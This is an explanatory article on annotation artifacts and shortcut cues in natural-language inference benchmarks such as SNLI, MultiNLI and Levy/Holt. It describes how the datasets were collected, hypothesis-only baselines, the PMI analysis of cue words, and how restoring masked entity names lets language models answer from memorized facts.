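# Entity-name artifacts and shortcut cues in natural-language inference benchmarks

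## What entailment benchmarks test and what a shortcut is

Natural-language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise, which is taken as given. It is also called recognizing textual entailment (RTE), and *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (Poliak, 2020) notes that many papers treat the two names as synonyms. Researchers use the task to test how well computer systems handle the meaning of text. Programs that translate, summarize or answer questions all have to draw inferences from text, so a single inference test could be used to compare them. A benchmark is a fixed set of premise-hypothesis pairs with an answer key.

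Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), one of the most widely used entailment benchmarks. It holds about 570,000 sentence pairs. The premises are mostly photograph captions, and online workers wrote the hypotheses. Nearly every pair has one of three labels. Poliak reprints an SNLI example with the premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". The hypothesis "A woman is on the phone" is labeled *entailment*, because a reader who accepts the premise would conclude that it is true. "A woman is walking her dog" is *neutral*, because the premise doesn't settle whether she is. "A woman is sleeping" is a *contradiction*.

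That last label is correct only if both sentences describe the same woman at the same moment. Bowman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pair of sentences that each report a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other if there was only one sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two. SNLI reduces the problem by tying premise and hypothesis to a single scene.

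Entailment in these benchmarks is also looser than entailment in logic, where A entails B only if B is true in every possible situation in which A is true. Under the guidelines for RTE-1, the first in a series of public RTE competitions, annotators were to accept a hypothesis when the inference was very probable but not completely certain. So the working standard is what a sensible reader would conclude with some background knowledge. It is clearly fair to rely on knowing what "champion" means but not on knowing who won Wimbledon, and much of the trouble with these benchmarks comes from knowledge that falls between these two cases.

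### Predicates, arguments and direction

A second benchmark, Levy/Holt, covers a narrower task with only yes-or-no answers. Each of its sentences states one relation, the predicate, between two things, the arguments. In "John shopped in IKEA", the predicate is "shopped in" and the arguments are John and IKEA. Holt (2019), in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, puts the predicate first, which would make this shopped-in(John, IKEA). The hypothesis keeps the premise's arguments and changes the predicate. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022) gives the example that "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA" but not "John drove to IKEA", since he may have taken the bus. The benchmark has no separate label for contradiction, so a hypothesis that the premise rules out and one that it leaves open both count as "not entailed".

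Keeping the arguments fixed makes it possible to test one thing at a time. Levy and Dagan (2016), in *Annotating Relation Inference in Context via Question Answering*, compare two inferences from "aspirin eliminates headaches". To infer "drugs treat headaches", a system must know that aspirin is a drug and that eliminating a headache is a way of treating it. Inferring "aspirin treats headaches" requires only the second fact.

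The arguments still matter because they fix the sense of the predicate. "Eliminate" implies "treat" when the object is a headache, but not when it is a patient. Once the sense is fixed, replacing John with Mary, or IKEA with another furniture store, must not change the answer. Many of the arguments in Levy/Holt are named entities, meaning particular people, places, organizations or other things referred to by name, and for the intended inference those names are interchangeable with others of their type.

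Few of these inferences hold without exception. Holt gives the example of Sam, who tutors at Macquarie University. Normally that means Sam works for Macquarie, but he might only be using a room there. Holt therefore defines the task as judging how strongly one should believe that relation q holds between a given pair of arguments, knowing that relation p does. A system built this way returns a score for each item, and someone has to choose the minimum score that counts as a yes.

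Entailment is directional when it holds only one way. "John shopped in IKEA" entails "John went to IKEA", but not the other way around, because he may have gone to meet a friend in the cafeteria. Entailment that holds both ways is symmetric, as between the paraphrases "arrived at" and "got to".

The direction of entailment matters when a program answers questions from a text. Bijl de Vroe's *Temporality and modality in entailment graph induction* gives the example of a user who asks whether Arsenal played Manchester yesterday, and a text reporting that Arsenal won against Manchester. The text answers the question because winning entails playing. Suppose instead that the text reports only that the two teams played, and the user asks whether Arsenal won. The two predicates are as closely related as before, but the text doesn't answer the question. A program that relies only on relatedness will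 answer yes in both cases.

One test is to take pairs of predicates where entailment holds in only one direction and give the system each pair in both orders. The directional subset of Levy/Holt is built this way. A system whose score doesn't depend on the order of the two sentences must give the true item and its false reverse the same score, so it can do no better than chance, as Holt notes. This is a strength of the design, but a system that beats chance hasn't necessarily learned the direction of entailment, because other things may also change when the sentences are swapped.

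### Artifacts, shortcuts and where the cues come from

An annotation artifact is a pattern in a dataset, left by the way people made it, that predicts the label without the intended inference. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, use the term for patterns that arise when workers write hypotheses on request. When workers are asked for a sentence that is definitely false of a photograph, an easy way to write one is to include "not" or "nobody". If thousands of workers do this, the word "nobody" comes to predict the label "contradiction", whatever the premise is. Gururangan and colleagues stress that artifacts don't make any single example incorrect. The sample as a whole leans towards certain kinds of entailment and contradiction, so checking items one by one for errors will not reveal the problem.

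A shortcut is a model's use of such a regularity, or of memorized knowledge, in place of the intended inference. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts more generally as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In its stock example, a network trained to recognize cows can often succeed by detecting grass, because most photographs of cows show them on grass. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, the network will score well whether it has learned to detect cows or grass. Telling the two rules apart requires photographs of cows in other places, such as on a beach.

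Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which is in the data, from the decision rule a model learns. This distinction is useful for NLI too. A model can ignore an artifact in a dataset, or take a shortcut through something it memorized elsewhere, even if the dataset carries no trace of its builders' habits. Finding an artifact therefore shows that a model could score well by using a shortcut, but showing that a particular model did so takes further evidence about that model.

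The cues that matter for entailment benchmarks come from three places.

One source of shortcuts is the people who made the dataset, as with "nobody" above. These cues are often entirely in the hypothesis, so researchers can look for them with a hypothesis-only baseline, a model that predicts the label from the hypothesis alone.

Another cue is the overlap between the two sentences. An easy way to write an entailed hypothesis is to delete words from the premise, so a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise is more likely than most to be entailed. But overlap doesn't guarantee entailment. "The dog chased the cat" does not entail "the cat chased the dog", though both contain the same words. Hiding the premise will not expose this cue, because overlap depends on both sentences. In Levy/Holt, the two sentences normally share their arguments whatever the label, so shared names alone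 reveal little about the label, but shared words in the predicates still can. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", but the reverse entailment fails. Checking whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise gives the right answer in both directions, because "tons" and "of" appear only in the longer sentence.

The last source is what a model learned before the test. Large language models train on enormous amounts of text and can later retrieve some of what it states about the world. In an RTE item that Poliak reprints, the premise describes Boris Becker as a former professional tennis player for Germany, and the hypothesis is that he is a Wimbledon champion. He is one, but the premise doesn't establish this, so the correct label is "not entailed". A model that answers from what it learned about Becker in training will get this wrong.

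Perhaps more often, remembering helps a model answer correctly. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, use the premise "Google bought YouTube" and the hypothesis "Google owns YouTube". The correct answer is yes, but a model that ignores the premise and recalls who owns YouTube will also answer yes, so the answer doesn't show which method the model used. Reversing the pair distinguishes the two methods. A company can own something it never bought, so "Google owns YouTube" does not entail "Google bought YouTube", but a model that recalls the purchase will still answer yes.

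People are prone to this too. Levy and Dagan worried that an annotator who reads that Eritrea invaded Ethiopia would agree that Eritrea borders Ethiopia because she already knows that it does. Invading a country doesn't imply bordering it, since Italy also invaded Ethiopia and shares no border with it.

A model also learns from text how common words are, which can help it guess the direction of entailment. Specific predicates tend to be rarer than general ones, and entailment often runs from the specific to the general, as from "sprint" to "run". Guessing that the rarer predicate entails the more common one will therefore often be right. McKenna and colleagues describe this pattern as a fact about natural text with no direct relationship to meaning. Unlike a worker's habit of using "nobody", it would remain however carefully someone wrote the test items.

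### How the benchmarks are scored

SNLI results are usually given as accuracy, the share of items that a model labels correctly. Its three labels are about equally common, so blind guessing scores roughly one in three. For Levy/Holt, where a model produces a score and the cut-off for "yes" is adjustable, researchers mostly use precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's "entailed" answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all true entailments that the model finds. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

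precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose a test has ten items, five of them true entailments, and a model answers "entailed" six times and is right four times. Its precision is 4/6, or 67%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. A stricter cut-off for answering "entailed" would usually raise precision and lower recall. Plotting precision against recall at every cut-off gives a curve, and the area under that curve (AUC) measures how well the model ranks true entailments above false ones. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.

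The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) that a model gets by guessing at random depends on the test set. Its precision equals the share of true entailments in the test at every level of recall, so its AUC equals that share too (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). For the Levy/Holt test data, *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* reports 892 true entailments among 1,784 items in the directional subset (50%) and 2,831 among 12,921 in the full test set (about 22%). An AUC of 0.5 is therefore no better than guessing on the directional subset but well above it on the full set.

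The same paper proposes a correction, normalized AUC. Write r for the share of true entailments:

normalized AUC = (AUC − r) / (1 − r)

The numerator is the model's gain over random guessing, and the denominator is the largest gain possible. Random guessing scores 0% and a perfect model scores 100%. On the directional subset r is 0.5, so a model with an AUC of 0.745 gets (0.745 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.49, or 49%. The AUC of 0.5 from the previous paragraph becomes 0% on the directional subset and about 36% on the full set.

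A normalized AUC of 49% means that the area under the model's curve was 49% of the way from chance to a perfect score, not that the model answered 49% of the items correctly. If one model scores 80% with the premise visible and another scores 50% with it hidden, the 30-point difference does not measure genuine inference, because the two models may be getting many of the same items right for different reasons.

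## 2015–2016: How SNLI and the Levy–Dagan dataset were collected

The shortcuts a benchmark allows depend a good deal on where its sentences came from. For SNLI, Bowman's team paid people to write the hypotheses. A year later, Levy and Dagan took both halves of each pair from existing material and paid people only to judge them. Holt later re-annotated their dataset to make Levy/Holt.

### SNLI: one new sentence for each label

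In 2015, the hand-labeled entailment datasets were too small to train neural networks. Bowman and colleagues reported that the RTE datasets had fewer than a thousand examples each, and that the largest alternative of similar quality had 4,500 training examples. To collect hundreds of thousands of examples, they hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

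Each worker saw a caption from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. The captions, which other online workers had written for earlier research, tend to be literal descriptions of a scene. The SNLI workers never saw the photographs, because the label had to be recoverable from the text alone. The instructions told them to use "only the caption and what you know about the world" to write three new captions: one definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the examples were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch", respectively.

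This is an efficient way to get three classes of equal size, but it meant that workers knew the label before choosing their words. Each label takes little work in the sample answers, which replace "dogs" with "animals", add a purpose, or put the dogs on a couch. Someone writing hundreds of hypotheses could reuse the same few changes. A few workers had reused one sentence under many captions, and a help page warned against this. There was no minimum length, and hypotheses averaged 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for premises. In 2018 researchers showed that habits like these had left cues that could be used to predict many of the labels without the premise.

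Bowman and colleagues checked the labels by sending about 57,000 finished pairs, including all 20,000 in the development and test sets, to four more workers each. With the writer's intended label, each pair had five votes, and any label with at least three became the official one. For example, the premise "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella" received three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction, so the pair counts as neutral. All five votes agreed on 58% of the pairs, and only about 2% had no label with at least three votes. The official label matched the writer's intended label 91% of the time. After finding that some early checkers were guessing at random, the team used only about 30 trusted workers.

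However, checking pairs one at a time couldn't expose annotation artifacts. All five annotators correctly judged that "The man is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a man inspecting a uniform. But "sleeping" would contradict many captions of people doing things, so it was a convenient word for anyone asked to write something false.

The original SNLI paper contains a hint of the problem. Bowman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on counts of overlapping words, the words and two-word phrases in the hypothesis, and pairs of words or phrases across the two sentences. The classifier did not work out which parts of the sentences correspond, yet it surprised them by scoring 78.2% on the test set, about the same as their best neural network. Without the features for particular words, it scored 50.4%. Some of those features came from the hypothesis alone, but the team did not report a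 result using only those, so we can't tell how much of the 78.2% came from comparing the sentences and how much from the hypothesis alone.

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) extended the method to ten genres, including fiction, government reports and telephone conversations. The resulting dataset, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs. Workers again wrote one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect sentence for each premise, so the habits this request encourages could carry over to the new genres.

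### Levy and Dagan: judging text that already exists

Levy and Dagan thought an existing dataset of inferences between predicates was biased. It came from *Crowdsourcing Inference-Rule Evaluation* (Zeichner, Berant and Dagan, 2012), which took rules that computer programs had learned from text, such as "X observe Y → X celebrate Y", and applied each one to a phrase found on the web. This rule, for example, turns "they observe holidays" into "they celebrate holidays". Crowd workers then judged whether the second phrase followed from the first. The project produced 6,567 judged examples for $1,000.

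Levy and Dagan objected that a pair could enter this dataset only if a program had already proposed the rule behind it. Such a dataset can show how many of a program's rules are bad, but not how many good inferences the program missed. They described the bias as being towards one program, DIRT, which treats predicates as similar when they occur with similar arguments. That is too narrow, since Zeichner and colleagues pooled the rules of four learning methods, of which DIRT was one. The objection still holds for any inference that all four missed. (Dagan was an author of both papers.)

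Levy and Dagan instead started with factual questions from existing collections and rewrote 573 of them by hand into a single form, as in "Which food is included in chocolate?" Each has a type (food), a relation (is included in) and an argument (chocolate). Many of the available questions were about sports and celebrities and didn't suit the text collection they planned to search. They acknowledge that their selection of questions might introduce some bias, though not towards any particular inference method.

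The text collection consisted of more than 63 million distinct subject-relation-object triples, which they had extracted from phrases in Google Books. One was "chocolate is made from the cocoa bean". For each question, a program retrieved the triples that met three conditions:

1. One argument is the same as the question's (chocolate).
2. The other argument is of the type the question asks for, according to WordNet, a database that sorts words by kind.
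3. The relation is different from the question's.

The first two conditions are meant to make the arguments fit the question, so that only the relation remains to be judged. To keep the candidates varied, the program allowed each relation at most three times and each answer at most seven times per question. The search produced 30,703 pairs of questions and candidate answers.

In the finished dataset, the candidate answer is the premise, and the question, turned into a statement, is the hypothesis. Nobody wrote either one to fit a label, whereas an SNLI worker might write "sleeping" because the task calls for something false. Other regularities could remain. The dataset draws on 573 questions, and each question's relation appears in about 29 final examples on average. If some questions attracted more correct answers than others, the hypothesis alone would help predict the label.

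Levy and Dagan showed workers one question at a time with about 20 candidate answers. Workers marked each candidate as answering the question, not answering it, or making no sense, and five people judged every candidate. Levy and Dagan kept an example only if at least four of the five agreed, a stricter rule than SNLI's, and dropped the nonsensical candidates. This removed almost half of the pairs and left 16,371 examples, of which 3,147 (19%) were positive. They blamed the losses mainly on careless annotators.

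Levy and Dagan, in *Evaluating Relation Inference via Question Answering*, the supplement to their paper, explain how they dealt with those annotators. In about 300 of the 1,500 questionnaires they planted one candidate that clearly answered the question and one that clearly didn't. Workers who got either wrong had to go back and fix their answers before they could finish. Levy and Dagan also counted how often each worker was alone against the other four, and computed an "insurgency" rate:

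insurgency = N_minority / (N_examples + 25)

They discarded all work by anyone who scored above 20%. A worker who was alone on 30 of 100 examples scores 30/125, or 24%, and is excluded. Adding 25 to the denominator makes it harder to exclude people who did only a few examples. Someone who was alone on two of five scores 2/30, or about 7%, and is kept.

To check the crowd's labels, Levy and Dagan labeled 594 pairs themselves. They agreed with 91.3% of the crowd's positive labels, and the crowd had found 86.2% of the pairs that Levy and Dagan considered positive. The whole annotation cost $375, or about two cents per finished example, compared with about 15 cents for Zeichner and colleagues. Holt thought the low price was a reason to recheck the labels, and found that many of the positive ones had the direction of entailment wrong.

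The question format also allows workers to endorse entailments that don't strictly hold. *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity* (2022) gives the example of the question "Which medicine cures the infection?" and the candidate answer "Griseofulvin is preferred for the infection". A worker who accepts this answer is in effect saying that "is preferred for" entails "cures". The answer is sensible, but a doctor might prefer a drug that only keeps an infection under control. For *SherLIiC*, a later dataset of the same kind, Schmitt and Schütze (2019) instead presented the premise to workers as a fact and asked whether it was certain that the hypothesis was also true.

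### The name that workers didn't see

SNLI's instructions invited workers to use their knowledge of the world. Levy and Dagan wanted to exclude knowledge about the particular answer. A worker who remembered that Eritrea borders Ethiopia might accept "Eritrea invaded Ethiopia" as an answer to "Which country borders Ethiopia?" The label would then reflect a fact about Eritrea rather than a relation between "invaded" and "borders".

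Levy and Dagan replaced the answer with its type, so the worker read "[COUNTRY] invaded Ethiopia". Without the country's name, the worker couldn't look up the fact in memory and had to think about invasions. Ethiopia's name had to stay visible because the remaining argument helps determine the predicate's meaning.

After the labeling, Levy and Dagan put the answer back so that premise and hypothesis would share two actual arguments, as in the dataset of Zeichner and colleagues. They wanted this format because a method that works on such sentences can be used directly in an application. The Ethiopian example becomes the premise "Eritrea invaded Ethiopia" and the hypothesis "Eritrea borders Ethiopia", with the label "not entailed". Annotators chose that label without seeing the name "Eritrea", which is included in the input to a model tested on the dataset.

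Schmitt and Schütze describe the data as having a type on one side and a concrete expression on the other, which is the form the workers saw. The Levy/Holt items that McKenna and colleagues print have concrete arguments on both sides, as in "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Some restored answers are ordinary nouns, such as "the cocoa bean", rather than names.

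Masking the entity names protected the labels by keeping Levy and Dagan's annotators from relying on what they knew about the entities. Restoring the names left the labels correct, but it let models rely on that kind of knowledge. This hardly mattered in 2016, because the systems Levy and Dagan tested compared predicates and had no stored facts about entities such as Eritrea. Large language models do have such facts, and McKenna and colleagues later found that these models use the names to recall them.

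### The shared-word baseline

Levy and Dagan noticed another cue themselves. The retrieval program rejected candidates whose relation was identical to the question's, but it let through relations that shared a main word. To see how far this alone would take a system, they built a baseline that reduces words to their dictionary forms, or lemmas, so that "used" and "uses" both become "use". It answers "entailed" when four conditions hold:

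1. The premise's relation contains every content word of the hypothesis's relation.
2. The two relations share a verb.
3. The order of the arguments fits the active or passive voice of each relation.
4. Both relations are negated, or neither is.

The first condition is the word check that classifies "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice" correctly whichever sentence is the premise. The baseline has no information about what the extra words mean, so it would also infer that a drug cured a disease from the premise that the drug "tried to cure" it.

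Levy and Dagan ran every other method on top of this baseline, and performance fell dramatically without it. They considered the baseline's strength "probably more of a dataset artifact" than a finding about the methods. They could have avoided it by removing all pairs with shared lemmas, but they left those pairs in. Schmitt and Schütze later tried a close variant of the rule on SherLIiC, where it was right 91% of the time when it answered "entailed" but found only 9% of the entailments.

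Of the other methods, only an entailment graph added much to the baseline. This is a network of predicates whose links, learned from text, indicate which predicate entails which. The methods that added little included a very large collection of paraphrases and two measures of how similarly words or relations are used in text. Even the best combination found less than a quarter of the positive examples when at least 80% of its "entailed" answers had to be correct. Levy and Dagan took this as support for their complaint about the earlier dataset, because if existing methods miss most of the inferences needed to answer ordinary questions, a benchmark built from their output will too.

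## 2018: Models that predict the label without reading the premise

Bowman's team didn't report how well a model could do on SNLI's hypotheses alone. In 2018, researchers on three separate projects tested this by training models on the hypotheses and labels without the premises. They published within a few months of each other.

*Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data* (Tsuchiya, 2018) reports a model that labels 63.3% of SNLI's test items correctly without reading the premise. Always giving the most common label is correct for 34.3% of them, and a model that can't see the premise would be expected to do no better, because the correct label depends on the premise. In Tsuchiya's example, the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool" follows from "Two boys are swimming in the pool", contradicts "Two women are swimming in the pool", and is neutral if the premise is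 "Two girls are playing basketball".

That model was Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. For each label, it multiplies the label's overall frequency by the frequency of each hypothesis word under that label, then picks the label with the largest product. It ignores word order. Gururangan and colleagues got 67.0% with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses single words and two-word phrases. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% with a neural network in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*.

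MultiNLI's labels were harder to predict without the premise, but FastText still scored 53.9% on test items from the genres it had trained on and 52.3% on items from other genres. Always giving the most common label would score about 35% on either set.

### The words and the habits behind them

One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", omits the people's sexes and replaces an exact number with a minimum. The neutral hypothesis adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family". The contradictory hypothesis uses "not" to say that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Gururangan and colleagues found signs of the same writing habits across the dataset.

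Workers who had to write a true sentence tended to replace specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument" and "beach" with "outdoors". These general words therefore predict entailment, as do "some" and "at least".

To write a neutral sentence, workers added a plausible detail that the caption didn't confirm or rule out. "Tall", "sad", "popular", "first" and "favorite" predict neutral, and "because" often introduces an invented reason.

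Annotators could write a false sentence by negating the caption ("nobody", "no", "never") or by describing something incompatible with it, using words such as "sleeping" or, where the caption mentions clothing, "naked". "Cat" is also on the list, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. This pattern is consistent with workers deleting words from the premise to write entailed hypotheses and adding words to write neutral ones. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

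Gururangan and colleagues think the sample answers in SNLI's instructions, which also generalize and add a purpose, probably primed the workers to do the same. They didn't test this, but Parmar, Mishra and colleagues later found the same effect in other benchmarks, mostly for question answering (*Don't Blame the Annotator*, 2022). In one of them, about 36% of the sample questions began "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the questions that workers then wrote. In the two benchmarks where they compared questions written with and without samples, the favored pattern was much rarer without them.

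### Measuring how strongly a word predicts a label

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

Here p(word, label) can be read as the share of all hypotheses that contain the word and have the label. A PMI of zero means no association, and a positive value means the word and label occur together more often than chance would predict.

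Suppose a dataset has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label. The counts in this table are invented:

| Word | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 600 | 600 | 600 | 1,800 |
| sleeping | 5 | 15 | 80 | 100 |
| zebra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For "sleeping" and contradiction, with natural logarithms:

PMI = log [ (80/3,000) / ((100/3,000) × (1,000/3,000)) ] = log 2.4 ≈ 0.88

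The PMI of "sleeping" and entailment is log 0.15, or about −1.90. "A" has a PMI of zero with every label, although it is by far the most common word.

"Zebra" appears only once, in a contradiction, yet its PMI with that label is log 3 ≈ 1.10, higher than that of "sleeping". Because a single occurrence is almost no evidence of an association, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. The counts for "zebra" become 100, 100 and 101, and its PMI with contradiction falls to about 0.01. The counts for "sleeping" become 105, 115 and 180, which gives a PMI of about 0.30 if the three labels remain equally common. Words that are both frequent and unevenly distributed across the labels now rank higher.

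Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used a different formula in December 2025 to find telltale word pairs in SNLI:

score(pair, label) = log(count of the pair with that label) × log [ p(label | pair) / p(label) ]

The term p(label | pair) is the share of the pair's appearances that have the label. Taking the logarithm of the count keeps very common pairs from dominating the ranking. With the plain count, the top pair for contradiction is "in the", even though only 42% of its 33,127 appearances are in contradictions. With the logarithm, the top pair is "nobody is", and all 1,784 of its appearances in the training data are in hypotheses labeled "contradiction".

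| Label | Word pair | Appearances | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | nobody is | 1,784 | 100% |
| Contradiction | at home | 1,848 | 93% |
| Contradiction | is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% |
| Neutral | tall human | 587 | 100% |
| Neutral | sad man | 323 | 97% |
| Entailment | this picture | 817 | 94% |
| Entailment | a human | 1,236 | 93% |

"Tall human" combines two of the habits. The worker has generalized a man or woman to "human" and added "tall", a detail that the caption doesn't mention and that determines the label.

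The few words at the top of such lists account for only part of the effect. The 15 pairs that Román Jaimes ranks highest for contradiction appear about 19,400 times in total, so they can occur in at most 3.5% of SNLI's roughly 549,000 training hypotheses. Most of the accuracy must come from large numbers of weaker cues. All three labels can be predicted from the hypothesis to a similar degree, so the effect isn't mainly due to negation. Tsuchiya's classifier correctly labeled 68% of the entailed hypotheses, 61% of the neutral ones and 61% of the contradictory ones.

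### Easy and hard items

To find out whether the leading models of the time used these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set in two. The items that fastText labeled correctly without the premise formed the "easy" subset, and the rest formed the "hard" subset. The researchers then trained three high-performing models on complete pairs and scored them on each subset. The MultiNLI figures here are for the genres that the models had trained on.

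| Model | SNLI full | SNLI easy | SNLI hard | MultiNLI full | MultiNLI easy | MultiNLI hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Every model did at least 20 points worse on the hard items. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts and that their ability to recognize entailment had been overestimated.

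The second half of that conclusion seems right to me only in a limited sense, so it helps to look at what the hard scores rule out.

FastText scores zero on the hard items by construction, so a model that used only the same cues would score close to zero. These models scored between 56% and 73%, so they were also using the premise, or at least cues that fastText had missed. Artifacts may not explain the whole gap, since items whose hypothesis points to the wrong label may also be unusual or debatable.

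Tsuchiya ran a more direct test on two neural networks that process a sentence word by word. Trained on complete SNLI pairs, the networks scored 76.8% and 81.4%. When Tsuchiya replaced every word of the test premises with a symbol for an unknown word, they still scored 54.1% and 48.6%, well above the 34.3% they would have scored by always choosing the most common label. Almost all of this advantage came from items that the Naive Bayes classifier had also labeled correctly. On the rest, the networks scored about 34%. Both had therefore learned to predict labels from hypotheses, even though their training data always included the premise. This doesn't show that they ignored the premise when they had one, and researchers still disagree about how much a hypothesis-only score proves.

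The hard subset also contains artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, making it a cue against contradiction. Discarding the easy items would also discard sound inferences, such as from "dog" to "animal". They thought balancing the cues across the labels might be better than deleting the items that contain them.

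### Ten datasets, made in three ways

Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only network on ten datasets to see whether the way people build a dataset affects how well its hypotheses alone predict the label. In two, SNLI and MultiNLI, workers wrote hypotheses to fit a label. In five, the hypotheses came from existing text or from programs, and people only judged the pairs. The other three were automatic conversions of datasets built for other tasks.

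| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Labeled pairs | Hypothesis-only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written to fit a label | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Written to fit a label | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| JOCI (everyday inferences) | Judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% |
| SciTail (school science) | Judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK (captions edited by rule) | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
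| MPE (four captions as premise) | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 (one adjective added or removed) | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SPR (properties of participants) | Converted | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ (automatic paraphrases) | Converted | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR (what a pronoun refers to) | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets. Its gains were largest on SNLI, at 35 points, and were 7 points or less on the judged datasets. This fits the idea that sentences written to match a label give that label away, but differences in dataset size weaken the comparison. The four datasets with no gain are also the four smallest, and a network trained from scratch on a few thousand sentences may miss cues that are there. Tsuchiya's Naive Bayes classifier also detected no cues in SICK,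 labeling nearly every item "neutral", but Gururangan and colleagues cite work from 2014 in which negation was highly predictive of SICK's labels.

One premise in DPR is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and its hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs". The hypothesis contains everything in the premise, so a capable reader could answer correctly without seeing the premise. The model still scored 50% on DPR. A score at chance therefore shows only that one particular model found no usable cue, not that none exists.

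The same caution applies to newer datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark on Southeast Asian culture, reports hypothesis-only scores of 21% to 29% and treats them as evidence against simple artifacts, because random guessing would give 33%. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On a test with three equally common labels, a model that always answers "neutral" gets an average F1 of 17%, so a low F1 may just mean that the model gave nearly the same answer every time.

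In the two converted datasets with gains, the hypotheses give away the labels in other ways. FN+ replaces single words with supposed paraphrases, and bad replacements often produce broken sentences, such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 sentences by hand and found signs that the model used bad grammar as evidence against entailment. SPR has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient". Anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label these without a premise, and the hypothesis-only model beat the best published system's score of 80.6%. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this from an accident of wording because the model is using a real fact about the world, though it still infers nothing from the premise.

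Levy and Dagan's dataset was not among the ten. It belongs with the judged datasets and is probably closest to SciTail, whose hypotheses also come from questions and can each appear with several premises. The 7-point gain on SciTail suggests that hypotheses in a dataset built this way can reveal something about the label, but much less than in SNLI.

### The writing task rather than the workers

Crowd workers want to finish quickly, which gives them a reason to reuse easy tricks. Better writers would solve the problem if this were the only cause.

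For *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) hired 19 professional annotators and discouraged them from using systematic patterns. When the annotators wrote hypotheses from scratch, as MultiNLI's crowdworkers had, a hypothesis-only model scored 57.9%. It scored 56.8% on a MultiNLI sample of the same size (8,500 pairs), so the professionals had left about as many cues as the crowdworkers.

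Changing the task made a much larger difference. The hypothesis-only score fell to 40.4% when annotators edited a prefilled copy of the premise, and to 45.1% when they edited a different but similar sentence. Accuracy with both sentences visible fell by only about two points in each case, so noisier labels can't explain the drop. In the hypotheses written from scratch, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. Editing the premise largely removed this link between negation and contradiction. The comparison is imperfect because many annotators worked on several of the tasks in turn and had received more feedback by the time they reached the later ones.

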